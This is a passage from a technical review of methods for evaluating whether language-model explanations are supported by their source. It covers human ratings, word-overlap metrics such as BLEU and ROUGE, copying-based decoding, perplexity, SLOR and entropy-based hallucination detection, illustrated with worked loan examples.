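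A more serious limit is that raters did not directly judge whether the explanations were supported. Clinciu and colleagues treat informativeness as related to correctness, but raters answered a question about relevance. A relevant explanation can be false, and raters may not notice.

Ratings of an explanation's general quality can conflict with ratings of its correctness. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) compared an OpenAI language model's explanations of automated decisions about loans and diabetes risk with fixed template answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, nine experts rated the language model's explanations higher for usefulness (4.19 against 2.94) but lower for factual correctness (3.82 against 4.54). Eleven laypeople also found them more useful, but saw no significant difference in correctness.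 An automatic score that perfectly predicted usefulness would therefore have favoured the explanations that the experts considered less accurate.

Feustel and colleagues found that even the three most consistent experts barely agreed on factual correctness. Their agreement was 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A low correlation between an automatic score and such ratings might be partly due to unreliable ratings, so a good validation study needs raters who check individual statements against the source.

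### Does the explanation justify the answer?

In *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021), four models answered questions about images and explained their answers. Raters judged whether each explanation justified the answer, given the image and the question, which is closer to judging support. They first had to answer the question themselves, and Kayser and colleagues discarded the judgements of raters who got it wrong. Three people rated each explanation on a four-point scale from "no" to "yes". With 3,566 rated explanations, the study was the largest of its kind at the time.

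The questions came from three datasets. VQA-X has simple questions about photographs, such as what activity someone is doing. e-SNLI-VE is a version of e-SNLI in which a photograph replaces the first sentence. VCR uses scenes from films and often requires guesses about people's motives or what they would do next. The Spearman correlations with the human ratings differed widely between them:

| Score | All three datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
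|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings on VCR. Kayser and colleagues suggest that VCR explanations are more complex or speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. In their example, a girl in a picture looks happy. One correct explanation could point to her broad smile and another to a goal by her team, and the two would share almost no words.

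BERTScore compares meanings rather than exact words, so it should have performed better if paraphrase were the only problem. It did improve on BLEU and ROUGE, but its correlation on VCR was still only 0.138. The two explanations of the girl's happiness help to show why, since they give different reasons in different words. Even a metric that matched every synonym would still score them as different. Translation has much less of this problem, because the original text determines what the translation should mean.

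The ratings in this study also reflected more than whether the image supported the explanation. When listing shortcomings, raters marked about a fifth of the explanations in each dataset as untrue to the image and 15 to 31 percent as not justifying the answer sufficiently. For example, "because it's cloudy" may be true of the picture but is a poor reason for saying that the sea is not calm. The correlations don't separate these failings. Kayser and colleagues also included only explanations of correct answers, so the results don't show how the automatic scores behave for explanations of wrong ones.

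### Explanations with several steps

An explanation with several steps can go wrong in more ways than a single sentence can. In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) sorted the errors in step-by-step reasoning into nine types and had five experts mark them in model-written explanations from five datasets. The totals below are the number of explanations with each error across the five datasets.

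| Error type | Meaning | Explanations with this error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Leaves out information needed to reach the answer | 396 |
| Factuality | Contradicts the source | 165 |
| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or do not follow | 159 |
| Redundancy | Includes true information that the answer does not need | 86 |
| Commonsense | Gets general knowledge wrong | 85 |
| Grammar | Uses faulty or unnatural language | 31 |
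| Hallucination | Adds information that is not in the source and is irrelevant or wrong | 27 |
| Arithmetic | Makes a mistake in a calculation | 10 |
| Repetition | Repeats an earlier step | 10 |

"Hallucination" here excludes contradictions of the source, which Golovneva and colleagues count under factuality and most other studies call intrinsic hallucinations. It also excludes true, relevant additions, because reasoning often needs general knowledge that the problem does not state.

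By far the most common error was a missing step. An explanation can omit a step without containing anything unsupported, or include every necessary step along with an invented detail. Either error reduces its word overlap with a reference, so a single similarity score can't show which one occurred.

One result in this study seems to contradict the evidence against ROUGE. Golovneva and colleagues took human-written explanations from six datasets and altered half of them, for example by deleting a step, negating one or inserting a random one. They then measured how well each metric separated the altered explanations from the rest, using Somers' D, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. On every dataset, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L all scored 1.000 for at least one kind of alteration.

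Golovneva and colleagues explain that ROUGE could easily detect altered explanations in this test because the unaltered ones were exact copies of the references. The copies scored 1, and almost any change to the wording would lower the score. A real model rarely reproduces a reference word for word, so its correct and wrong explanations almost all score below 1 and are much harder to separate. Even in this favourable test, ROUGE was weaker at detecting changed arithmetic operations. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign can make a calculation wrong but changes only one token.

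In another test, Golovneva and colleagues used the experts' verdicts on explanations written by models, mostly by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. This time they compared each explanation with its source instead of a reference. They reported the strongest result for each dataset across the nine error types, which makes every metric look better. ROUGE-L reached 0.56 on e-SNLI and about 0.25 to 0.28 on two sets of problems involving numbers. On two sets of commonsense questions it was negative, at −0.44 and −0.48, so explanations with the error tended to overlap more with the source than explanations without it. Someone using ROUGE-L on a new dataset would not know in advance whether a high score was a good or bad sign.

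### References that go beyond the source

Even a metric that measured similarity of meaning perfectly would mislead if the reference were wrong. Human references often include information that isn't in the source, as Maynez and colleagues found with the BBC summaries. Suppose the reference in the loan example had been "The loan was refused because her income fell when she changed jobs." An explanation that repeated this invented reason word for word would get a perfect score on both BLEU and ROUGE. "The loan was refused because her income was too low", which the source supports, would get a ROUGE-1 of only 0.58 because it contains seven of the reference's twelve words.

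Human explanations have this fault too. Kayser and colleagues had people judge 300 human-written explanations from each of their datasets without knowing which were human. The judges found that the explanation failed, fully or weakly, to justify the answer in 9 percent of judgements for VQA-X, 12 percent for VCR and 17 percent for e-SNLI-VE.

One question in VCR is what would happen if one character in a film scene gave another a bottle of wine. The answer is that the second character would drink until he was drunk, and the human explanation is that he is sad and that sad people tend to drink too much. The image might show that he looks sad, but the rest is a generalisation about people. A model's explanation would overlap more with the human one if it repeated that generalisation than if it described only what is visible.

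A reference explanation can be right for one source and wrong for another, as the e-SNLI-VE dataset shows. Kayser and colleagues took explanations that people had written about photo captions for e-SNLI and paired them with the photographs, which usually contain more information. In one example, the caption says that a man and woman are getting married, and the claim to check is that they are inside a church. The caption leaves this open, but the photograph shows an outdoor wedding, so an explanation that the couple might or might not be in a church would be sound only for the caption. Kayser and colleagues found that 36 percent of the explanations were incorrect before any corrections, and they had to filter and partly rewrite them. Similar mismatches could arise whenever someone writes a reference using different evidence from what the model receives.

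Fact-checking carries this risk because journalists often know things about a claim that aren't in the evidence given to a model. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, Marinov (2025) compared a language model's explanations with those of journalists at PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site. He removed the journalists' explanations from the evidence so that the model couldn't copy them. His similarity score gave 90 percent of the weight to closeness in meaning and 10 percent to shared words. He expected explanations more similar to the journalists' to score higher on four automatic measures of support.

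He found only partial agreement, for two of the four measures. The automatic measures may be flawed, and he concludes that none of them reliably detects hallucinations. But the comparison alone can't show that they are flawed, because an explanation could follow the evidence closely and still differ from a journalist's. He therefore also tested the measures by adding unsupported sentences to explanations, which is better evidence because the error is known in advance.

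Golovneva and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on the reference by combining it with the source. Their hallucination score compares each step with both and penalises it only if it resembles neither. If aₛ is the step's similarity to the source and aᵣ its similarity to the reference, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is:

$$(1 - a_s) \times (1 - a_r)$$

An explanation's score is 1 minus the largest penalty of any step. Suppose the step "she changed jobs" has a similarity of 0.3 to the source. If its similarity to the reference is also 0.3, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the score is 0.51. If the reference mentions the change of jobs, the step's similarity to the reference might be 0.9. The penalty then falls to 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the score rises to 0.93, although the source supports the step no more than before.

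Golovneva and colleagues included the reference to avoid penalising relevant general knowledge, such as the formula for velocity in a physics problem. But if the reference contains an unsupported claim, the same claim in the explanation is not penalised either. Similarity is also a weak test of support. "Her credit was too low" closely resembles "her income was too low", so a step that gives the wrong reason could receive only a small penalty.

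A stricter remedy would be to compare the explanation only with the parts of the reference that the source supports. This would stop the score from rewarding matches with unsupported claims in the reference, but it would still penalise valid reasons that the reference omits. It would also require a reliable way to check the reference against the source, and anyone who had one could use it to check the explanation directly.

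### Comparing whole systems

BLEU is easier to defend as a way to compare translation systems. Reiter's review found mostly high correlations with human judgement for that purpose. Differences in wording also tend to average out over a large test set, and professional reference translations are supposed to convey exactly what the original text says.

Explanations differ in both respects, because writers choose their reasons as well as their words, and the references often add information. Averaging could still help if all the systems gave similar reasons and differed mainly in how often they were wrong. This may be why the BLEU scores of Camburu and colleagues' three models were in the right order. But if one system tends to give the kind of reason the annotators favoured and another tends to give an equally valid kind, a larger test set will not remove the resulting difference in their scores.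 Schuff and colleagues cite one of their earlier studies, in which even large differences between systems' automatic scores on this kind of task did not show up in human ratings.

They also tested HotpotQA, a public question-answering leaderboard whose systems explain an answer by selecting sentences from Wikipedia articles. For example, a question about the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi needs one sentence that places the town in the Kalahari and another that gives the desert's size. The leaderboard compares the selected sentences with those that human annotators chose and combines the result with a score for the answer. Paraphrase does not affect the comparison, because every system picks from the same sentences.

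Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5, even though each score and rating was an average for a whole system. The scores for answers did track people's ratings of whether the answers were correct. The scores for explanations did not clearly track any rating of how much an explanation helped people judge or understand the answer. Removing differences in wording was evidently not enough to make overlap a good measure of an explanation's value.

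The correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the human ratings also fell over time. Schuff and colleagues calculated it for systems submitted within 12 months of each other, and found that it went from moderately positive to negative in later periods. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with ten real systems, since each 12-month period contains only a few of them. The later systems may also have been more similar in quality, which would weaken the correlation even if nobody had tried to exploit the score.

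## Does sharing words with the source show support?

Researchers can compare an explanation directly with its source instead of with a human-written reference. Nobody then has to write a reference, and an explanation can't earn credit for repeating a reference's unsupported claims. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) used this comparison in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* to study systems that reply with the help of a document. They cite evidence that more than 60 percent of the human replies in their three collections of conversations go beyond the document, so similarity to those replies would have been a poor guide to whether the document supports a system's reply.

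The simplest measures still count the words an explanation shares with its source, on the assumption that an explanation that shares more words is more likely to follow from the source.

### How to measure overlap with the source

Source n-gram precision is BLEU's n-gram precision computed against the source instead of the reference. In the loan example, the source is "The loan was refused because the applicant's income was below the limit. Her credit history was good." The reference, "The loan was refused because her income was too low," is true, and eight of its ten words occur in the source. Explanation B, which blames her credit, also shares eight of its ten words with the source, because "credit" occurs in the source's second sentence. Explanation A, "She did not earn enough to qualify," is supported by the source but shares no words with it.

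Longer n-grams don't distinguish the true sentence from B. Each shares five of its nine word pairs with the source, three of its eight 3-grams and two of its seven 4-grams. Ignoring common words such as "the" and "was" doesn't help either. That leaves "loan refused income low" and "loan refused credit low", and each shares three of its four words with the source.

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) introduced Knowledge-F1 for conversations in which a person had written a reply using a known passage. Knowledge-F1 is the ROUGE-1 F1 score between a model's reply and that passage. With the loan source as the passage, the true sentence and B both have a precision of 8/10 and a recall of 8/17, so both score 0.59.

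Coverage and density measure extractiveness, or how far a text copies its source. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, defined them to describe the writing styles in a collection of 1.3 million news summaries. A program reads the text from left to right, marks the longest run of words that also occurs in the source, and carries on from the end of that run. If |E| is the number of words in the explanation, F the set of marked runs and |f| the number of words in a run, then:

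$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{f \in F} |f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of words that come from the source. Density also depends on how long the copied runs are, because it squares their lengths. The true loan sentence has the runs "the loan was refused because" (5 words), "her" (1) and "income was" (2). Its coverage is 8/10, and its density is (25 + 1 + 4)/10, or 3.0. The runs in B are "the loan was refused because" (5), "her credit" (2) and "was" (1), which give the same values.

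| Explanation | Supported? | Knowledge-F1 | Coverage | Density | Share of words in ROUGE-L's subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loan was refused because her income was too low. | Yes | 0.59 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| The loan was refused because her credit was too low. (B) | No | 0.59 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| She did not earn enough to qualify. (A) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only ROUGE-L scores the true sentence and B differently, and it gives B the higher score. The words "her", "credit" and "was" occur in that order in the source, so all eight of B's shared words fit into one common subsequence. In the true sentence, "her" comes before "income", but the source has them in the opposite order, so a common subsequence can include only one of them.

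Grusky and colleagues did not present coverage as a test of truth. They added density because a summary can reuse many of an article's words in a different order and still convey new ideas.

### When overlap tracks support

A sentence copied whole from the source is nearly always supported, so word overlap can be a useful sign of support if the model mostly either copies the source or invents.

The conversation study that introduced Knowledge-F1 gives the best evidence in its favour. It compared a language model that replied from memory with versions that first searched Wikipedia. Researchers from the laboratory read 100 replies from each system and marked a hallucination if some of the reply was factually incorrect or mixed up ideas. The table shows the systems' average overlap with the human reply and with the passage behind it, on conversations about topics that were absent from training.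 (Both scores are multiplied by 100.)

| System | Overlap with the human reply | Overlap with the passage (Knowledge-F1) | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.7 | 15.0 | 68.2% |
| Search, RAG-Token design | 21.7 | 20.8 | 17.0% |
| Search, FiD-RAG design | 20.4 | 27.8 | 7.9% |

Knowledge-F1 ranks the three systems correctly, but overlap with the human reply reverses the order of the two search systems. The two measures also disagreed when RAG-Token read 25 documents for each reply instead of five. Overlap with the human reply rose, but Knowledge-F1 fell and the hallucination rate rose to 21.5 percent.

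These scores are averages for whole systems. A higher Knowledge-F1 is not always better, because a reply that repeated the passage word for word would score 100. Human replies scored 35.9 in one collection and 5.2 in another, where people chatted about films.

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) tested whether overlap could identify individual unsupported sentences. They used machine summaries of news articles from CNN/DM, which contains CNN and Daily Mail articles, and XSum, the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues also studied. The summaries copy far more in CNN/DM than in XSum. One model trained on CNN/DM copied 35 percent of its summary sentences whole from the article and another 34 percent as an unbroken part of an article sentence. The same type of model trained on XSum never copied in either way, and 74 percent of its word pairs did not occur in the article.

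Durmus and colleagues first discarded every summary sentence that was an exact copy or an unbroken part of a source sentence, because such sentences are very likely to be supported. Annotators then judged whether the remaining sentences were faithful to the article. For the automatic scores, the researchers compared each summary sentence with every sentence of the article and took the average. The correlations with the human judgements were:

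| Overlap with the source | CNN/DM, Pearson | CNN/DM, Spearman | XSum, Pearson | XSum, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.13 | 0.16 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.16 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.10 |

On CNN/DM the correlations are statistically significant but very weak, and the highest accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in the rankings. On XSum none of them is distinguishable from zero. The CNN/DM correlations would probably have been higher if the researchers had kept the exact copies, but recognising that a copied sentence is supported doesn't require a metric.

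Scoring against the source instead of the human-written summary did not clearly improve the correlation with faithfulness. ROUGE-1 against the human-written summary had a Pearson correlation with faithfulness of 0.15 on CNN/DM and 0.05 on XSum. On the same sentences, a method based on answering questions about the text, covered in a later section, reached 0.32 and 0.26.

The amount of copying was also a poor guide to which model was more reliable. In the CNN/DM sentences that annotators judged, the model that copied most had only 13 percent new three-word sequences, and on average 70 percent of annotators called its sentences faithful. A newer model, BertSum, had 39 percent new sequences, yet on average 95 percent of annotators called its sentences faithful.

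### Separating better support from more copying

Making a model copy more from its source can reduce unsupported statements. This may be useful, but it does not show that the model has become better at paraphrasing the source. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) developed a way to distinguish the two kinds of improvement.

They worked mainly with headlines that a model writes from the first sentence of a news article. First they sorted the training examples by the coverage of the human headlines and divided them into four groups. They then trained one model on each group, without any technique for improving support. These four control models show how much support a developer can gain from copying alone. Three annotators judged each of 200 headlines per model:

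| Training headlines | Coverage of the model's headlines | Judgements of "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Joining these four points gives a curve, and a method improves what Ladhak and colleagues call "effective faithfulness" only if it lies above the curve. The next table compares an ordinary model, trained on all the examples, with three methods for improving support. Loss truncation ignores training examples that the model predicts especially poorly, since these often contain unsupported content. DAE training ignores individual words that an automatic checker marks as unsupported. The selector, Ladhak and colleagues' own method, takes the headlines from the four control models and, among those that a trained checker marks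 as supported, picks the one with the least copying. The values in the last column are read off straight lines between the control points.

| Method | Coverage | Judgements of "supported" | Control with the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

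Loss truncation and DAE training both score three or four points higher than ordinary training, but they also copy more from the source. Neither does better than a control model with the same coverage, so copying alone could explain the apparent gains. Both score slightly below the controls, but 200 headlines per model are too few to show that they are worse. DAE training did beat the controls on a second collection, of how-to articles, so its benefit may depend on the material.

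The selector's result is more encouraging, because it copied much less than the ordinary model and its headlines were still supported slightly more often. Ladhak and colleagues also tested an ideal selector that used the annotators' verdicts to choose among the four headlines. It reached 98 percent support with only 63.6 percent coverage. A supported headline in fairly new wording was therefore nearly always available, and the difficulty was recognising it.

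The same control would also help in research on explanations. If a new method raises the share of supported explanations from 80 to 86 percent, readers need to know whether coverage rose too.

### Unsupported text that copies and supported text that doesn't

Dziri and colleagues examined how a metric scores supported and unsupported text. They collected about 12,000 replies from four dialogue systems, each trained on three collections of conversations. Annotators marked each reply as fully supported by the source document, not fully supported, or too generic to convey information. About 70 percent were not fully supported.

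BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and single-word F1, all calculated against the document, had higher medians for supported replies than for unsupported ones. But when Dziri and colleagues divided the replies by density, unsupported replies with a lot of copying scored higher on average than supported replies written in new words. A cut-off on such a score would therefore accept many hallucinations and reject many sound paraphrases.

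Generic replies such as "I don't know about that" had lower median scores than unsupported replies, even though they make no false claim about the document. An explanation such as "The file does not give a reason" could likewise score below one that gives a made-up reason in the file's vocabulary.

The scores also depended on document length. Documents in the three collections averaged 27, 215 and 271 words. In the two collections with longer documents, supported replies scored almost the same as unsupported ones. Part of the cause, at least for F1, may be how the score is calculated. A ten-word reply copied entirely from a 27-word document has an F1 of at most 20/37, or 0.54. For a 271-word document, the maximum is 20/281, or 0.07, although the reply is just as well supported.

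Using precision alone removes this penalty but can give unsupported explanations high scores. A long document contains most common words somewhere, so many of the words in an invented explanation will also appear in the document. For a 50-page loan file, single-word precision would probably be high whatever reason the explanation gave.

Dziri and colleagues found that more sophisticated metrics, including some that compare meanings, also favoured copied text. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) similarly suggests that trained metrics that need no reference may rely partly on word overlap, length and perplexity.

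### Making a model copy more

When an explanation copies the source's wording, a reader can quickly find the quoted phrases in the source, and the model has fewer opportunities to invent names and numbers. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) increased copying without retraining the model.

Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. BLooP adds a fixed bonus, α, to each candidate v that would form a pair of adjacent tokens found in the source:

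$$L'_v = \begin{cases} L_v + \alpha & \text{if (previous token, } v) \text{ occurs within a source sentence} \\ L_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the loan example, "history" would get the bonus after "credit", because the source contains "credit history". Iyer and Caragea used word pairs because a bonus for single words would promote every word in the source regardless of context, while longer sequences rarely match. The method stops adding the bonus when the model is about to end its summary, so that summaries don't get longer.

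They tested three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on news articles and scientific papers. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair written with the bonus and the other without it. The version with the bonus was more faithful in 18 percent of the pairs, less faithful in 8 percent, and tied in the other 74 percent. Annotators saw no difference in readability in any pair and were almost evenly divided on which version was more informative.

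Iyer and Caragea describe the gain in faithfulness as significant, but the 50 pairs included only nine wins (18 percent) and four losses (8 percent). If the bonus had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27 percent of the time. The result is promising but needs a larger test.

BLooP also made Llama's wording less varied. On CNN/DM, Llama used 2.0 percent of the human summaries' new words (those absent from the article), down from 4.0 percent. Iyer and Caragea accept this loss for the sake of better support. Ladhak and colleagues' objection has less force here, because BLooP is openly designed to increase copying. For an explanation of a loan decision, most readers would probably accept duller wording in exchange for fewer invented reasons.

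The bonus can also push a model towards a false reason, because it depends only on which words are adjacent in the source. Suppose the model has written "The loan was refused because her". If we ignore capital letters, as in the other loan calculations, the source contains the pair "her credit" but not "her income". With the earlier invented probabilities, the model gives "income" 0.8 and "credit" 0.05. Llama's setting of α was 3, which multiplies the odds of a promoted word against any other by e³, or about 20. This raises the weight of "credit" from 0.05 to about 1.0, above the 0.8 for "income", so the false reason becomes the most likely continuation. In practice the method compares several possible continuations before choosing one, which might correct the mistake.

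### Errors that copying does not prevent

Many false statements need few words that are not in the source, and some need none:

| Error | Source | False explanation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added negation | Her credit history was good. | Her credit history was not good. | 0.83 |
| Dropped negation | The loan was not refused. | The loan was refused. | 1.00 |
| Swapped roles | The bank sued the applicant. | The applicant sued the bank. | 1.00 |
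| Lost attribution | The applicant claims that the bank lost her file. | The bank lost her file. | 1.00 |
| Two true sentences spliced together | The loan was refused because the applicant's income was below the limit. Her credit history was good. | The loan was refused because her credit history was good. | 1.00 |

Text copied verbatim from the source is usually supported, but it may not be if the copy leaves out an attribution. "The bank lost her file" is copied word for word from a source sentence, but in the source it is only a claim.

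The spliced explanation is even worse than B because it turns a point in the applicant's favour into the reason for refusing her. It consists of two five-word runs from the source, so its density is 5.0, compared with 3.0 for the true sentence. Real models make this kind of mistake. One article in the study by Durmus and colleagues reported that the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, had died a few weeks after her 117th birthday. A model wrote that she "has died on March 5, 1898." Every word of the model's sentence is in the article, and its density is 5.2.

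Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, examined which errors automatic scores tend to miss. Annotators marked the errors in 2,250 machine summaries from CNN/DM and XSum. The researchers divided the errors into three groups:

- Errors within a statement, such as a wrong action, person, date or place.
- Errors in the links between statements, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or a false order of events.
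- Statements that a reader cannot check against the article, because they add outside information or are too ungrammatical to understand.

Pagnoni and colleagues tested how much each group of errors contributed to a metric's correlation with human judgement by removing the errors in that group and measuring how far the correlation fell. They used partial correlations to control for differences between models and between collections. ROUGE-L was best at detecting statements that readers could not check. It had a low correlation with errors in the links between statements and a negative correlation with errors within a statement.

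They calculated ROUGE by comparing each summary with the human-written one, so the result does not apply directly to overlap with the source. But they also calculated BERTScore, which compares meanings, against the article. It had much the same weakness. Most of its success came from statements that readers could not check, and little came from errors within a statement.

The examples that Pagnoni and colleagues give for their categories suggest why. Their source text, like the earlier example of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, is about the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and it also mentions the 2014 outbreak. The sentence "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014" has the wrong date, but all its words are in the source, and its density is 10.2. "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" adds outside information, which lowers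 its coverage to 0.8 and its density to 1.2. New information usually adds new words, whereas a wrong date or person can come from elsewhere in the source.

This matters for explanations because they depend heavily on links between statements. Reversing cause and effect in the loan sentence, for example, requires no new words.

Overlap also does not measure whether a conclusion follows from the source. Suppose the source is "The limit was 30,000 euros and her income was 24,000 euros." The explanation "Her income was 6,000 euros below the limit" is supported, but the source contains neither "6,000" nor "below", so its coverage is 0.75. A wrong result of 4,000 euros would have the same coverage. If the model skipped the subtraction and wrote "Her income was 24,000 euros below the limit," the explanation would be false, but its coverage would rise to 0.88.

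## What does perplexity reveal about fluency and hallucination?

Researchers use perplexity to judge how well a text reads and, separately, to look for signs of hallucination. Both uses assume that bad text has high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability. This is often true, but good text can have high perplexity because its words are rare, and false text can have very low perplexity.

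### Rare words and bad grammar

A language model gives a low probability both to a word that breaks the grammar of a sentence and to a correct word that people seldom use, so both raise perplexity in the same way.

A model that has not read the source might give "remuneration" and "the" the same probability, 0.0002, as the missing word in the loan sentence, "The loan was refused because her ... was too low." "Remuneration" fits the gap but is formal and rare, while "the" is very common but makes no sense there. If the other nine words each have a probability of 0.5, as before, both sentences have a perplexity of 4.37, even though only the one with "the" is ungrammatical.

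SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects for this by comparing the probability of each word in its context with how common the word is in general. If P_M(S) is the probability that the model gives to sentence S, P_u(S) is the product of the general frequencies of its words, and |S| is the number of words, then:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\ln P_M(S) - \ln P_u(S)}{|S|}$$

Dividing by |S| stops long sentences from scoring lower just because they are long. The subtraction removes the penalty for rare words. A word raises the score if the context makes it more likely than usual, and lowers the score if the context makes it less likely. The table shows what the word in the gap contributes before the division by |S|. (The frequencies and probabilities are invented.)

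| Word in the gap | General frequency | Probability in context | Perplexity of the sentence | Contribution to SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 2.19 | +7.60 |
| remuneration | 0.0000001 | 0.0002 | 4.37 | +7.60 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 4.37 | −5.52 |
| credit | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 2.05 | +8.29 |

"Income" and "remuneration" are each 2,000 times as likely in this context as in general, so they contribute the same amount. "The" is 250 times less likely than usual, which gives it a negative value. SLOR therefore separates the formal sentence from the broken one.

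Correcting the score for word frequency doesn't separate the true sentence from the false one. "Credit" gets the highest value in the table because people often mention credit when they talk about refused loans. The correction makes the score a better measure of fluency, but it doesn't make it a measure of support.

### Why good writing is not the most predictable

Lower perplexity would still be a poor target for a writer, even if every word were equally common. Suppose that at each step a model gives a probability of 0.5 to one word and 0.05 to each of ten others, and that people choose their words with these same frequencies, so no model could predict them better. Half of the words in a human text then have a probability of 0.5 and the rest 0.05, which gives the text a perplexity of about 6.3. A program that always picks the most likely word produces text with a perplexity of 2.

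The program's text is about three times as predictable as the human text, and nobody writes that predictably. People regularly choose words that are not the most likely ones, partly because those words carry the information. A perplexity far below that of human writing is therefore a warning sign in itself.

Repetition is the extreme case. Language models are good at copying recent text, so a sentence is much easier to predict the second time. Suppose each word of a ten-word sentence about a loan has a probability of 0.5 when it first appears and 0.9 in every later copy. The sentence alone has a perplexity of 2.00. Lower perplexity counts as better, so the score improves with each repetition, to 1.49 for two copies in a row and 1.25 for five.

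Very high perplexity can help a developer find garbled output, but low perplexity doesn't distinguish clear prose from text that repeats itself in a loop.

### How uncertainty can give a mistake away

The argument for using perplexity to detect hallucinations is that a model without enough information to predict the next word spreads the probability over many candidates instead of putting most of it on a few. Whichever word it then writes will have a fairly low probability, and a text full of such words has a high perplexity.

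Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, measure this spread directly with entropy. If p_v is the probability of candidate v, the entropy at one position in the text is:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Entropy is 0 when one candidate has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. The next table gives the entropy for the word after "The loan was refused because her" in four invented states of a model.

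| State of the model | Probabilities | Entropy | Probability of the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the right reason | income 0.9, credit 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Is guessing | income, credit, savings and rent 0.25 each | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| Is confident of a wrong reason | credit 0.9, income 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Has the right reason and several words for it | income 0.4, pay 0.3, salary 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.4 |

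A detector based on uncertainty would correctly flag the guess. It would miss the confident error because the numbers are identical to those of the right answer. It might also flag the last state, where the model is unsure only about the wording.

*Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bodla, Bhatnagar and Yang, 2026) takes lower perplexity as a sign of reduced predictive uncertainty. That is a fair reading of the score, but a model can also assign high probability to a false statement. How well perplexity detects hallucinations therefore depends on how many of them are uncertain guesses and how many are confident errors, which only experiments can show.

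Villani and colleagues tested ten language models on eight collections of questions, with 500 answers for each pairing of model and collection. Another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, was used to label which answers were hallucinations. The next table gives the average AUROC over the eight collections for two of the ten models. Two of the detectors in the table need several answers to the same question. SelfCheckGPT checks whether a model's other answers agree with the first, and Kernel Language Entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

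| Detector | Answers needed | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | One | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Several | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | Several | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Perplexity did better than guessing on all eight collections with both models, and on average it matched or beat SelfCheckGPT with a fraction of the computation. Its AUROC ranged from 0.57 on general-knowledge questions to 0.78 on arithmetic word problems, both with Llama 3 8B. A developer who has tested it on one kind of question therefore cannot assume that it will work on another.

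An AUROC of 0.66 indicates a real but weak signal. If the scores of correct answers and hallucinations followed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches half of the hallucinations would also flag 28 percent of the correct answers. In the median experiment, 27 percent of the answers were hallucinations, so out of 100 answers the detector would flag about 14 hallucinations and 20 correct answers.

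These were short answers to questions. Perplexity would probably do worse on explanations, which are usually longer.

### Looking beyond the average

In a long text, averaging hides the effect of one wrong word. Suppose 49 of the 50 tokens in an explanation have an entropy of 0.30, and the remaining one, a guess, has an entropy of 1.39. The mean entropy rises only from 0.30 to 0.32, but the maximum rises to 1.39.

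Villani and colleagues investigated whether the full set of token entropies contains information that the average loses. For each model and collection, they pooled the entropies of all tokens in correct answers and, separately, in hallucinations. They compared the two pools using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A distance of 0.10 means that the share of tokens below some entropy cut-off differs by ten percentage points between correct answers and hallucinations.

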